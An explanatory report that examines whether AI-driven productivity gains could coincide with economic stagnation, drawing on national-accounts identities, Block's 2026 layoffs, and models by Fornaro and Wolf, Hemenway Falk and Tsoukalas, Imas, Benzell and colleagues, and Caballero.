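# Can AI raise productivity while the economy stagnates? Economic models, earlier technologies and the data so far

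## What productivity gains and stagnation mean, and how both can occur at once

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour of work. Over decades, it affects a country's standard of living more than anything else does, so economists usually expect a technology that raises it to benefit the whole economy. The spread of generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, has revived an old worry that automation might make individual firms much more efficient while the economy around them stagnates. This could happen if households that lose wages spend less, if work that machines cannot do limits growth in the rest of the economy, or if people produce fewer new ideas. "Productivity" and "stagnation" each have several meanings, so judging these claims requires being clear about which one is meant.

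In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced layoffs of more than 4,000 of its over 10,000 employees. He told shareholders that a "significantly smaller team" using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue was about 10% higher than a year earlier and gross profit was 22% higher, at $3.23 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). If the layoffs had taken full effect by then, gross profit per employee had roughly doubled. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because much of the growth came from lending. Cash App's consumer loans rose 40%, to $19 billion.

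Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also credited steady consumer spending. Block's customers earn most of their money from other employers, so Block could stop paying 4,000 people and lose few of its own sales. If thousands of firms did the same at once, the lost sales would be substantial, and it is unclear who would buy more to make up for them. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, quotes the abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap*, an economics paper based on the premise that each firm keeps the whole cost saving while most of the lost demand falls on its rivals. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports a pattern like Block's in a few AI-heavy American industries, where output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink.

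### Productivity, hours and output

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official American productivity figures and defines its measures in a handbook chapter, *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Labour productivity is real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital combined. TFP growth is output growth minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. Better technology raises TFP, as do better management and economies of scale.

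Labour productivity growth is roughly TFP growth, plus the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of costs, plus a smaller term for a more skilled workforce. If capital's share is 40% and firms give their workers 5% more equipment per hour, labour productivity rises by about 2% with no change in TFP. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), documents a surge in data-centre investment. A rise in output per hour could therefore come from the added equipment alone.

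The definition of labour productivity also yields the first of two identities, equations that hold by definition. Output equals output per hour times the number of hours, so for small changes

growth of output ≈ growth of labour productivity + growth of hours worked.

In the last quarter of 2022, for instance, BLS estimated that American business output rose 3.1% and hours rose 1.4%, both at annual rates, so productivity rose 1.7%. The identity doesn't require hours to rise or even hold steady. If productivity rises 5% and hours fall 5%, output is almost flat, falling by a quarter of one percent (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). Productivity can therefore grow rapidly while output stagnates.

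Whether flat output is bad news depends on why hours fell. Potential output is what an economy could produce with its workers and equipment fully employed. If hours fell because people retired or chose shorter weeks, potential output has stopped growing too, and the economy is producing all it can. If they fell because people who want work cannot find it, potential output has risen by about 5%, and actual output is about 5% below it.

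### Who receives the income, and who spends it

The second identity concerns spending. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts, and in BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, is the sum of final purchases:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports.

Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the purchases of households and firms already include foreign production. BEA also adds up the incomes that production generates, chiefly pay, profits and the allowance for wear on equipment. In concept this total equals GDP, because all the value of output is received by someone as income.

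As accounting, that equality answers the fear that automation destroys purchasing power. When a firm replaces a worker, the worker's wage becomes profit or a lower price for customers. But the equality doesn't show whether the new recipients spend the money, because it counts unsold goods as spending. A car that leaves the factory and finds no buyer is recorded as an addition to inventories, which is a form of investment. Output therefore equals measured spending even when sales are collapsing. The manufacturer with unsold cars then cuts production, and output falls. Aggregate demand is the total that households, firms, government and foreigners decide to spend on an economy's output.

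The labour share is the fraction of output, or of the income from it, that goes to workers. The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. The table shows the effects of the 5% productivity gain in a hypothetical economy with 100 million hours of work and constant prices.

| | Before | Hours fall 5%, hourly pay unchanged | Hours fall 5%, hourly pay up 5% | Hours unchanged, hourly pay up 5% |
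|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | $100 | $105 | $105 | $105 |
| Total output | $10.00 bn | $9.975 bn | $9.975 bn | $10.50 bn |
| Total wages | $6.00 bn | $5.70 bn | $5.985 bn | $6.30 bn |
| Other income | $4.00 bn | $4.275 bn | $3.99 bn | $4.20 bn |
| Labour share | 60% | 57.1% | 60% | 60% |

If hours fall and hourly pay stays the same, workers lose $300 million and owners of firms gain $275 million. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 30 cents (values chosen only for illustration), consumption falls by about $188 million, or 1.9% of output. Firms may then respond to lower sales by cutting more hours. This is the worry behind "Ghost GDP", a 2026 essay's name for output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate among households. If hourly pay instead keeps up with productivity, workers earn nearly the same total in fewer hours.

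Several things could fill the gap. Firms might pass their savings on as lower prices, so that each remaining wage buys more. Owners might invest their gains in new plant and equipment, or the government might spend more. Central banks could also cut interest rates. How far they would need to cut depends on the natural interest rate, which is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at which spending matches potential output. The natural rate falls when households and firms want to save more and invest less, and a central bank that follows it down makes borrowing cheap enough to restore spending. But a central bank cannot push its policy rate far below zero, and much of the theoretical dispute about AI and demand is over whether the economy would ever reach that limit.

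### Four meanings of stagnation

People who predict that AI will bring stagnation often mean different things by it. Four outcomes come up repeatedly, and the rest of this report refers to them by the numbers below.

1. Output stays below potential because total spending is too low.
2. The economy as a whole grows slowly, although some tasks speed up enormously.
3. Wages or living standards stagnate while output rises.
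4. The flow of new ideas slows.

In stagnation (1), the condition that John Maynard Keynes and Alvin Hansen put at the centre of economics in the 1930s, willing workers and usable machines stand idle. It is easily confused with mismatch, in which jobs exist but displaced workers lack the skills or live in the wrong place. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), offers some ways to tell the two apart. A broad rise in mostly short spells of unemployment points to weak spending. Signs of mismatch are many vacancies alongside high unemployment and a rising share of long-term or occupation-specific unemployment. The distinction matters because cheaper credit raises spending but does not retrain workers. Brault and colleagues also expect that inflation could rise during the transition while unemployment stays high, with expanding industries short of staff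 as contracting ones cut jobs.

Stagnation (2) can occur even when everybody has a job and spending is strong. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 20% of working time and does them ten times faster, while the other 80% of the work takes as long as before and the economy needs all of it. The time needed for a given output falls from 100 hours to 82, a productivity gain of 22%. Even if the automated tasks took no time at all, the gain would be only 25%. Spread over twenty years, that is about 1.1% a year, which is useful but modest. Government spending cannot help here, because there are no idle workers or equipment to put to use.

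Stagnation (3) is about distribution. Hourly pay equals output per hour times the labour share, so pay can stand still through a productivity boom if the labour share falls fast enough, as in the table's second column. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of why the share might fall. It treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to workers or to machines. Automation has a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that workers used to do. In this framework, displacement always lowers the labour share, and it may lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. The reinstatement effect works in the opposite direction, because new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. What Brault and colleagues call the productivity effect also counteracts displacement,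 because cheaper production increases the demand for labour in the tasks that machines have not taken.

The outcome depends on the relative strength of these forces, which the framework alone does not predict. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to American industries, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Living standards can also change differently from wages, since some households own shares and many receive public benefits.

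Stagnation (4) could go unnoticed for years while productivity figures look good. Firms can raise productivity by applying existing knowledge more cheaply, even as the supply of new knowledge, on which later TFP growth depends, dwindles. So far, most signs are that research is accelerating. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, and cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AlphaFold, an AI system, in protein research. But such results could occur even as researchers ask a narrower range of questions, so they do not rule out stagnation (4).

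One of these conditions can lead to another. A falling labour share (3) moves income towards people who spend less of it, which may cause a shortage of demand (1), and a slower flow of ideas (4) eventually slows growth (2). But each can also occur alone, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the others.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Much of the optimism about AI rests on classing it with steam, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition of the term in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

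Carollo and colleagues find that AI appears to meet all three criteria. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving rapidly, and firms are building new products around them, such as coding assistants, search tools and specialised chips. Brault and colleagues reach a similar view and add diagnostic imaging and autonomous vehicles to the list. The evidence is probably weakest for spread, since Carollo and colleagues also report that most firms do not yet use AI intensively, or use it at all. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore partly a forecast, though a reasonable one given how quickly adoption is growing.

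Large gains from a technology in this class can arrive late, because firms must first retrain people and reorganise their work, so weak figures in the early years don't rule them out. The three criteria also don't cover who receives the gains or whether spending keeps pace, so a technology could meet all three and still bring on stagnation (1) or (3).

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models show what follows from stated assumptions. *The AI Layoff Trap*, for example, shows that competing firms can automate too much even when all of them foresee the harm. Such a result establishes that an outcome is possible and under which conditions, but how likely it is depends on facts that the model takes as given. The history of earlier technologies covers their full course, including the later decades that AI has not yet had. But there are only a handful of such cases, and each coincided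 with wars, depressions and policy changes.

Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect because researchers can compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. In the studies of writing, document preparation and programming that Brault and colleagues review, AI assistants cut completion times by roughly 30% to 60%. But each experiment covers a single task and usually doesn't measure whether the employer sold more, cut staff or shortened working hours. Surveys of firms and records of workers come closer to measuring those outcomes and cover many more people. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters tend to be large and technically capable, so they might have done well anyway.

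Of these sources, only national statistics cover the whole economy, which is where stagnation (1) and (2) would have to appear. But it is hard to tell from them what caused a change. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates generative AI. BLS also leaves general government, households and non-profit institutions out of its main productivity measures, because statisticians estimate the output of those sectors largely from what their workers earn, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth. If AI allowed a public school to teach better with the same staff, the headline productivity figure would not change.

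## Models in which automation reduces spending

The claim that automation can destroy its own market is older than generative AI. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the technology writer Martin Ford argued that once machines do enough of the work, an economy built on mass markets must decline, because the people who buy the products depend on jobs for their income. In February 2026, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research with Alap Shah, brought the argument to a far larger audience.

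The essay, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, is written as a memo dated June 2028. Companies lay off white-collar staff to protect their margins, the dismissed staff spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by automating more. Citrini calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". The machines' output is the "Ghost GDP" described in the previous section. According to the essay, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so the damage spreads fast. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index loses 38%, and professionals with excellent credit records begin to struggle with their mortgages.

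Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a prediction, in a preface that OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have contributed.

### The accounting reply

Two days after the essay appeared, Flight (2026) replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He argues mainly from the spending identity that if real GDP rises, some category of spending must rise too, so measured output cannot grow while total demand collapses. He adds that profits do not disappear, because owners can reinvest or spend them and governments can tax them (Citadel Securities, 2026).

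This rules out Ghost GDP in its literal sense, apart from a brief build-up of unsold goods. But accounting identities apply only to output that firms actually produce, so they don't rule out firms producing less than they could. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI raises output per worker by 5%. If customers now want only 95 units, firms make 95 and need about 90 workers. The accounts still balance, at 95 units, and productivity is up 5%, but nearly a tenth of the workforce is idle.

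Flight accepts that a contraction is possible in principle if labour income falls and investment, public transfers or exports don't rise to offset it. He thinks this would require near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment and no limit on the growth of computing capacity. He especially doubts the last condition, because rapid automation would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

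The main dispute is whether the conditions are really so extreme. In one recent model, a modest shift of income from workers to owners is enough to cause a slump if the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged.

### A slump from a three-point shift in income

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework. Some tasks require workers. Machines can do the rest, and they are cheap enough that firms automate all of those tasks. Advances in AI increase the number of tasks that machines can do. In the paper's production function, capital's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that machines perform, so if machines do 40% of tasks, owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers receive 60%.

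Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, the richest tenth of households, value wealth for its own sake and save a rising part of their income as they grow richer. Money wages adjust slowly, so employment can fall below the number of people who want to work. In this closed economy without a government sector,

output = workers' wages + owners' consumption + investment.

Workers' wages are whatever part of output does not go to owners. Subtracting them from both sides leaves

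capital income = owners' consumption + investment.

The economy balances only when spending by owners and spending on new equipment together equal the income that owners receive. Now suppose that the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. Owners' wealth is then a fixed multiple of capital income, their consumption depends on that wealth, and investment replaces the wear on the same stock of equipment. Only one level of capital income satisfies the equation, and automation does not change that level. When capital's share rises, total output therefore has to fall until the larger share yields the same sum as before:

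new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share.

If output starts at 100 and capital's share is 40%, owners receive 40. If the share rises to 43% while owners' income stays at 40, output must fall to 93, because 43% of 93 is about 40. Workers' income drops from 60 to 53.

Fornaro and Wolf choose their parameters so that the same advance would raise output by 10% if everybody stayed employed. With a fixed interest rate, firms that expect weak sales do not add equipment, and without more equipment the new technology raises potential output by less than 1%. Putting the paper's parameter values into its formulas gives a fall in employment of about 13%, while output per worker rises by nearly 7%. This is stagnation (1) during a productivity boom. Each firm still automates because doing so cuts its own costs, but when all firms automate, their sales can fall. Fornaro and Wolf call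 this a "paradox of productivity".

Fornaro and Wolf describe their calibration as highly speculative. The change it assumes is large and fast, with capital's share rising by three points and half of that rise happening within a year. They also cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu in which the share rises by only 0.3 points, and with that figure the formula gives a loss of about 0.7%. The model has no reinstatement effect, since no new tasks for workers appear. Fornaro and Wolf also note that AI might speed up science, and that the prospect of faster growth could lift investment and owners' spending enough to raise demand.

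### What a central bank can do

The fixed interest rate is a benchmark for what happens without a policy response. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same shock produces a boom led by investment, and output rises over some years to 10% above its starting level. Workers' consumption falls at first, because the labour share drops immediately while the equipment that raises productivity takes time to build. It passes its old level only later. Workers therefore go through a spell of stagnation (3) even when policy succeeds.

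The central bank also faces early inflation, even though productivity is rising. Real hourly pay is output per hour times the labour share, so a fall in the share from 60% to 57% lowers real pay unless output per hour has risen by a little over 5%, and early on it has not. Because money wages are slow to fall, real pay falls through higher prices. Once the new equipment is in place, inflation falls to slightly below target. A central bank that refuses to tolerate the early inflation has to keep credit tight and accept unemployment.

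The second difficulty comes after the investment boom. The boom raises the natural interest rate at first. When it ends, workers, who now receive a smaller share of income, consume too little to replace the lost investment, and the natural rate falls below its starting point. In the basic version of the model the rate stays well above zero, but there it represents the return on physical capital, about 5.5%. Safe bonds pay much less. When Fornaro and Wolf assume a gap of five percentage points between the two, the natural rate on bonds starts near 0.5% and ends below zero. The central bank cannot cut its rate that far, and the economy settles into a lasting slump.

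By the paper's equations, the natural rate ends at about −0.35%, just below the floor of zero that Fornaro and Wolf set for the real interest rate. That small gap leaves output only about 2% above its starting level instead of 10%, because weak sales also discourage investment. With inflation at 2%, though, a policy rate of zero means a real rate of about −2%, which would be low enough to avoid the trap in this example. A bigger shift of income, or a lower initial natural rate, would bring the trap back.

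To address both difficulties, Fornaro and Wolf recommend that the government pay part of firms' wage bills or cut taxes on labour, and finance this with a lump-sum tax on owners. Cheaper labour holds down prices in the early years, and the extra income supports workers' spending later. In the example, a 5% subsidy would restore workers' share of output to 60% (0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 0.60). While everyone is employed, the subsidy raises consumption but reduces investment, because the central bank has to raise interest rates to keep total spending within what the economy can produce. In a slump, the subsidy raises both consumption and investment.

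### Why each firm ignores most of the damage

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms automate whatever they can. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead let firms choose how much to automate in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), and ask why firms that foresee the loss of customers would not automate less.

They consider a single sector with N identical firms, each of which has the same number of positions to fill with people or with AI. A person costs the wage *w* and AI costs *c*, so replacing one worker saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to hand over than the last. A firm that automates a fraction α of its positions pays an integration cost of *k*α²/2 per position, where *k* measures the difficulty. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, and owners spend nothing there.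 Each replaced worker therefore costs the sector

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

in sales. The firms charge the same price and split the sector's sales equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals bear the rest. It continues to automate until the saving on the next task just covers the integration cost and its own slice of the lost sales, which gives

α (firms competing) = (*s* − ℓ/N) ÷ *k*.

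Firms that decided together would count the whole loss:

α (firms deciding jointly) = (*s* − ℓ) ÷ *k*.

With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *k* = 1 and ten firms, the saving *s* is 0.7 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.35, of which the firm itself bears 0.035. Firms automate 66.5% of their positions if they compete and 35% if they decide jointly, which cuts workers' income by about 47% and 24.5% respectively. Owners also lose from competition. Compared with no automation, a firm's gain per position is 0.012 of a worker's wage if the ten firms compete and 0.061 if they all cooperate. The table shows why cooperation breaks down.

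| Gain per position for one firm | Its nine rivals automate 35% | Its nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

The firm earns more in the bottom row whatever its rivals do. Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Even firms that foresee the outcomes in the table still have reason to choose 66.5%. A monopolist would choose 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. The gap between the two rates widens as the number of competitors grows.

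Block's results are consistent with the bottom-left cell, where one firm automates heavily while most others hold back, so its rising gross profit is not evidence against the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits across an industry in which many firms are laying people off, which would be hard to explain with standard models of cost-cutting technology. They add that displacement has not yet been fast or broad enough to produce this pattern.

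### How much depends on the assumptions

Output never falls in the basic version of this model. Each firm produces the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, and the price drops until it all sells. Lost spending lowers prices and profits, and customers from outside the sector get more goods for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave those customers out when they conclude that workers and owners both lose. Their result supports a prediction of excessive automation and falling wage income, which is closer to stagnation (3) than to (1).

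The assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector has little effect on the result. If owners spent half of their profits there, as workers do with their wages, the automation rate would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%, according to the paper's formula for this case. Part of the wage bill that firms save goes to AI suppliers and integration work, and the model leaves out the spending in the sector that this money would support in a whole economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but a model of many sectors would also have to include the spending of everyone who earns a living from AI.

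Wages are also fixed in the basic version. If layoffs push them down, automation saves less and firms do less of it. But each firm still ignores its rivals' losses, and the problem disappears only when wages fall close to the cost of AI. Better AI would widen the gap between 66.5% and 35%. When a machine produces more than the person it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from the others by automating, but none gains market share because they all do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that prices would also fall, so their measure of welfare understates what buyers gain.

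The most important number is probably η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the gap vanishes. If they move into better-paid work, η exceeds 1 and competing firms automate too little, because each one captures only a fraction of the extra spending it creates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put η below 1, citing earlier research in which displaced workers had large, persistent earnings losses. They also acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect if the economy reabsorbs workers as fast as firms displace them.

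They then test whether each of several policies changes the firm's decision about the next task. Their formulas give these results for the same ten firms.

| Policy | Positions automated by competing firms | Positions automated if firms decided jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Firms give all profits to their workers | 63.6% | 35% |
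| Five of the ten firms agree to restrain themselves | 52.5% (the five members) | 35% |
| Retraining raises recovered pay from 30% to 65% | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income protects living standards, but it raises spending by the same amount however many workers a firm dismisses, so it does not change how many the firm chooses to dismiss. A profits tax does not change that choice either, because it reduces the gain and the loss from automating by the same fraction. Profit-sharing returns some lost spending to the sector, but no firm would adopt it voluntarily, since it would give up a dollar of profit to gain a few cents of sales. If some firms agree to limit automation, each still has a reason to break the agreement. Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much automation is worthwhile for everyone, mainly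 by raising the second amount.

Only the tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. Its rate, ℓ(1 − 1/N), equals the part of the lost sales that falls on the firm's rivals. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. A tax authority would have to measure each firm's automation, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. Firms might also move the automated work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a case for international coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy.

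### Customers who already have enough

Neither model produces an outright collapse like the one Ford and Citrini describe. Alex Imas looks for the conditions that would cause one in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026). He begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and everyone is better off. When machines then take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 units, while the machines could produce 10,000.

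His numerical version divides consumption into a baseline, which does not depend on income, and a part that does. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, the average MPC is 0.62. If firms produce only what consumers buy,

output = baseline ÷ (1 − average MPC) = 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.

Advanced AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. The average MPC drops to 0.235. Cheaper goods lift the baseline only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which is roughly half its earlier level even though the economy could produce far more than before.

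Imas argues that the labour share would have to fall very far for output to shrink, but in his formula this depends almost entirely on the baseline. With a baseline of 40, output falls once the labour share drops below about 57%, a decline of only three points. Keeping output at 100 with a labour share of 5% would require a baseline of 76.5. The result therefore depends on satiation, which is doubtful. Imas motivates it with lighting, whose price has fallen by a factor of about 40,000 since 1800 without a matching rise in use. But he also points out that people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel, and that AI could itself create new kinds of consumption for the wealthy owners who would have the money.

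The calculation also leaves out investment, so whatever owners save reduces total spending. Imas adds investment in a second example, starting at 15% of output. After the labour share collapses, keeping output at 100 would require investment of more than 50% of output. If investment only replaces worn-out equipment, output falls to about 37, lower than in the version without investment. The outcome then depends, as it does with Fornaro and Wolf's lower bound, on how far interest rates can fall and how many profitable projects appear when they do. There might be many such projects if AI makes new products possible.

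Imas concludes that the economy is unlikely to shrink. Automation would probably be gradual and leave people with an advantage in some work, such as jobs that depend on personal trust, and governments would respond long before output halved. He does expect weak demand to pull growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, and he warns that welfare could suffer badly even in a growing economy if many people lost their main source of income.

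Imas found no mention of a possible demand collapse in the growth forecasts he read, but Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé had already included demand limits in a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (2020). Growth models usually assume a single representative household, so who receives the income makes no difference. Gries and Naudé dropped that assumption. In their model, AI that substitutes easily for labour reduces aggregate demand and slows GDP growth despite the better technology. Growth can still disappoint when AI substitutes poorly for labour, because the economy fails to use all of its new capacity.

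### Why the remedies differ

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing automation, while Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidising employment, and the two proposals are less similar than they sound. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, output is the same at every level of automation, so limiting automation sacrifices only the savings on wages. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation raises potential output by 10%, so a tax high enough to stop it would prevent the boom as well as the slump. Fornaro and Wolf set their subsidy low enough that firms keep automating, and rely on workers' spending to buy the extra output.

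The disagreement over a universal basic income has the same cause. A basic income fails Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's test because it does not change how much firms automate. In an economy like the one Fornaro and Wolf model, a payment to workers, financed by owners, would raise output during a slump because it would move income to households that spend all of it. But it would not contain the early inflation, because it would not reduce the cost of labour.

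Imas prefers to spread ownership through a public investment fund, which would hold a stake in the growing capital share and pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with that state's oil wealth. He thinks this would damage investment less than taxes on AI companies. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, so that anyone who lost their wages would still have some capital. He also thinks the fund would guard against another danger, modelled by Seth Benzell and co-authors, in which output shrinks because people save too little.

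## Models in which saving and investment decide the long run

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the income that owners do not spend leaves firms short of customers. But over decades, that income can pay for factories, computers and buildings, and workers who have more equipment usually earn more. Most long-run models assume that interest rates adjust until firms invest everything households save, and that everybody who wants a job has one, so stagnation (1) cannot occur in them. Economists use these models to study whether automation leaves later generations with more or less capital, and therefore whether the whole economy (2) or wages (3) might stagnate.

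### When the savers lose their pay

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) gives the bleakest answer. In its model of two overlapping generations, the young work and save, and the old live on their savings. Some of the young write computer code, which firms use to make goods. Firms would always need programmers if code went out of date quickly, but if it lasts, each generation of programmers competes with the code that earlier programmers wrote.

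When code lasts longer, it is worth more, so at first programmers' pay rises. As the stock of code grows, firms need less new code, programmers move into other jobs, and pay falls. The young then save less, the next generation has less capital to work with, and output can end up lower than it was before code became longer-lasting. Benzell and colleagues summarise this as "today's supply reduces tomorrow's demand". Nobody in the model is unemployed, and the demand that falls is mainly demand for new capital, because the young can afford less of it.

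*The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, an essay on the macroeconomics of robots, explains why the mechanism depends on age. Young people save and earn mostly from their labour, while older people own most financial wealth and spend it down. A shift of income from wages to profits therefore lowers national saving.

One cycle is easier to follow in a simpler model from *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015). Firms can make the same product either with workers and ordinary equipment or with robots alone, and owners can turn equipment into robots at no cost. In an invented example, each period is a generation, and capital wears out within it. The young save 30% of their pay, and the old spend everything. At the start, each unit of capital earns 1.67. Then robots improve until each one earns 2.

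| | Before | First generation after | Later generations | Later generations, with a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30 | 30 | 27.4 | 30 |
| Workers' income | 100 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 100 |
| Owners' income | 50 | 60 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| Output | 150 | 151.3 | 146.1 | 151.3 |

Owners convert equipment into robots until the remaining equipment, about 23 of the 30 units, also earns 2. With less equipment, workers produce less, and their pay falls by 8.7% to 91.3. The old people who own the capital at that moment gain. But the young save 30% of their lower pay, so the next generation has only 27.4 units of capital, and output settles 2.6% below its original level despite the better robots.

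Later generations earn a higher return on what they save. By the usual measure of lifetime welfare, this makes up for their lower pay only if they save more than half of that pay when young. A big enough improvement can also reverse the fall in output. If each robot earned 10, output would rise to 163, although wages would drop to 41. Similarly, in some versions of the model used by Sachs and colleagues, small improvements reduce welfare while large ones raise it.

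The last column of the table shows the remedy, in which the government takes 8.7 from the old in each generation and gives it to the young. Workers then have 100 again, capital stays at 30, and the old still get more than the original 50. Benzell and colleagues also find that carefully designed redistribution prevents the decline, while cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting labour supply, can make things worse. A likely reason, given their model, is that weaker rights reduce the incentive to write new code, and shorter hours cut the pay from which the young save.

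### Who does the saving

The decline depends on old people leaving no inheritance and on the government not redistributing. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) object to the assumption that wage earners do all the saving, since most regular wage earners in the United States live from pay cheque to pay cheque. In their model, capitalists save and ordinary workers spend everything they earn.

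This changes the result for output. In the example above, the owners would need to reinvest only 2.6 of their extra 10 to keep capital at 30. But wages would stay at 91.3, because owners would put any further capital into robots. Wages recover only if some of the new capital is equipment that people use.

In Berg and colleagues' model, robots and traditional capital are complements. More robots make buildings and conventional machinery more profitable, so owners invest in those too, which eventually raises demand for human labour. Output per person rises by 30% to 240% in the long run. Most of this increase can come from the two kinds of capital making each other more profitable. When robots are very close substitutes for people, the direct gain from better robots accounts for only 6% to 16% of the increase.

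Wages in the benchmark model first fall and later rise above their old level. They stay low for about 12 years under the most favourable assumptions, and for 20 to more than 50 years under others. Workers could therefore face stagnation (3) for a whole working life while output booms. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' pay falls by 26% to 56% in the long run, while skilled pay rises by 56% to 157%. If robots are perfect substitutes for all labour, wages fall and never recover.

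### A boom that can pay for itself

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) assumes that owners save more as they grow richer and that workers save nothing. AI capital does workers' tasks, so income shifts towards owners as it spreads. Their additional saving lowers the return they require, which makes it worthwhile to maintain a larger stock of capital. The economy can then settle in either of two long-run states, and it might not reach the better one unaided. The table puts the parameter values from Caballero's June draft into the formulas of his July revision. He presents these values as illustrations, not estimates.

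| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 133 |
| Output | 100 | 111 |
| Wage | 100 | 104 |
| Workers' share of output | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| Annual return on capital | 3.0% | 2.6% |

If investors value capital accurately, an economy that starts in the low state stays there. AI capital would not yet earn the return that owners require, so they only replace what wears out. The economy can leave the low state only if investors overestimate the return on capital, in this example by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Share prices then rise, firms invest more, and the demand for funds raises interest rates for a while. Once capital is about 11% above its starting level, the economy can move on to the high state even if investors value it accurately.

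Investors become less optimistic as returns fall short of their expectations. If they start out overestimating returns by 0.6 points and revise their beliefs at an initial rate of 10% a year, the error is 0.3 points after ten years and 0.2 after twenty. The error needed to sustain the boom also shrinks, reaching zero at the 11% threshold. If investors' optimism falls below the level needed before the threshold is reached, prices crash and capital wears down to where it started. If it lasts until then, prices still fall, but the capital remains. Mild optimism that persists can therefore do more to raise capital in the long run than strong optimism that investors soon abandon.

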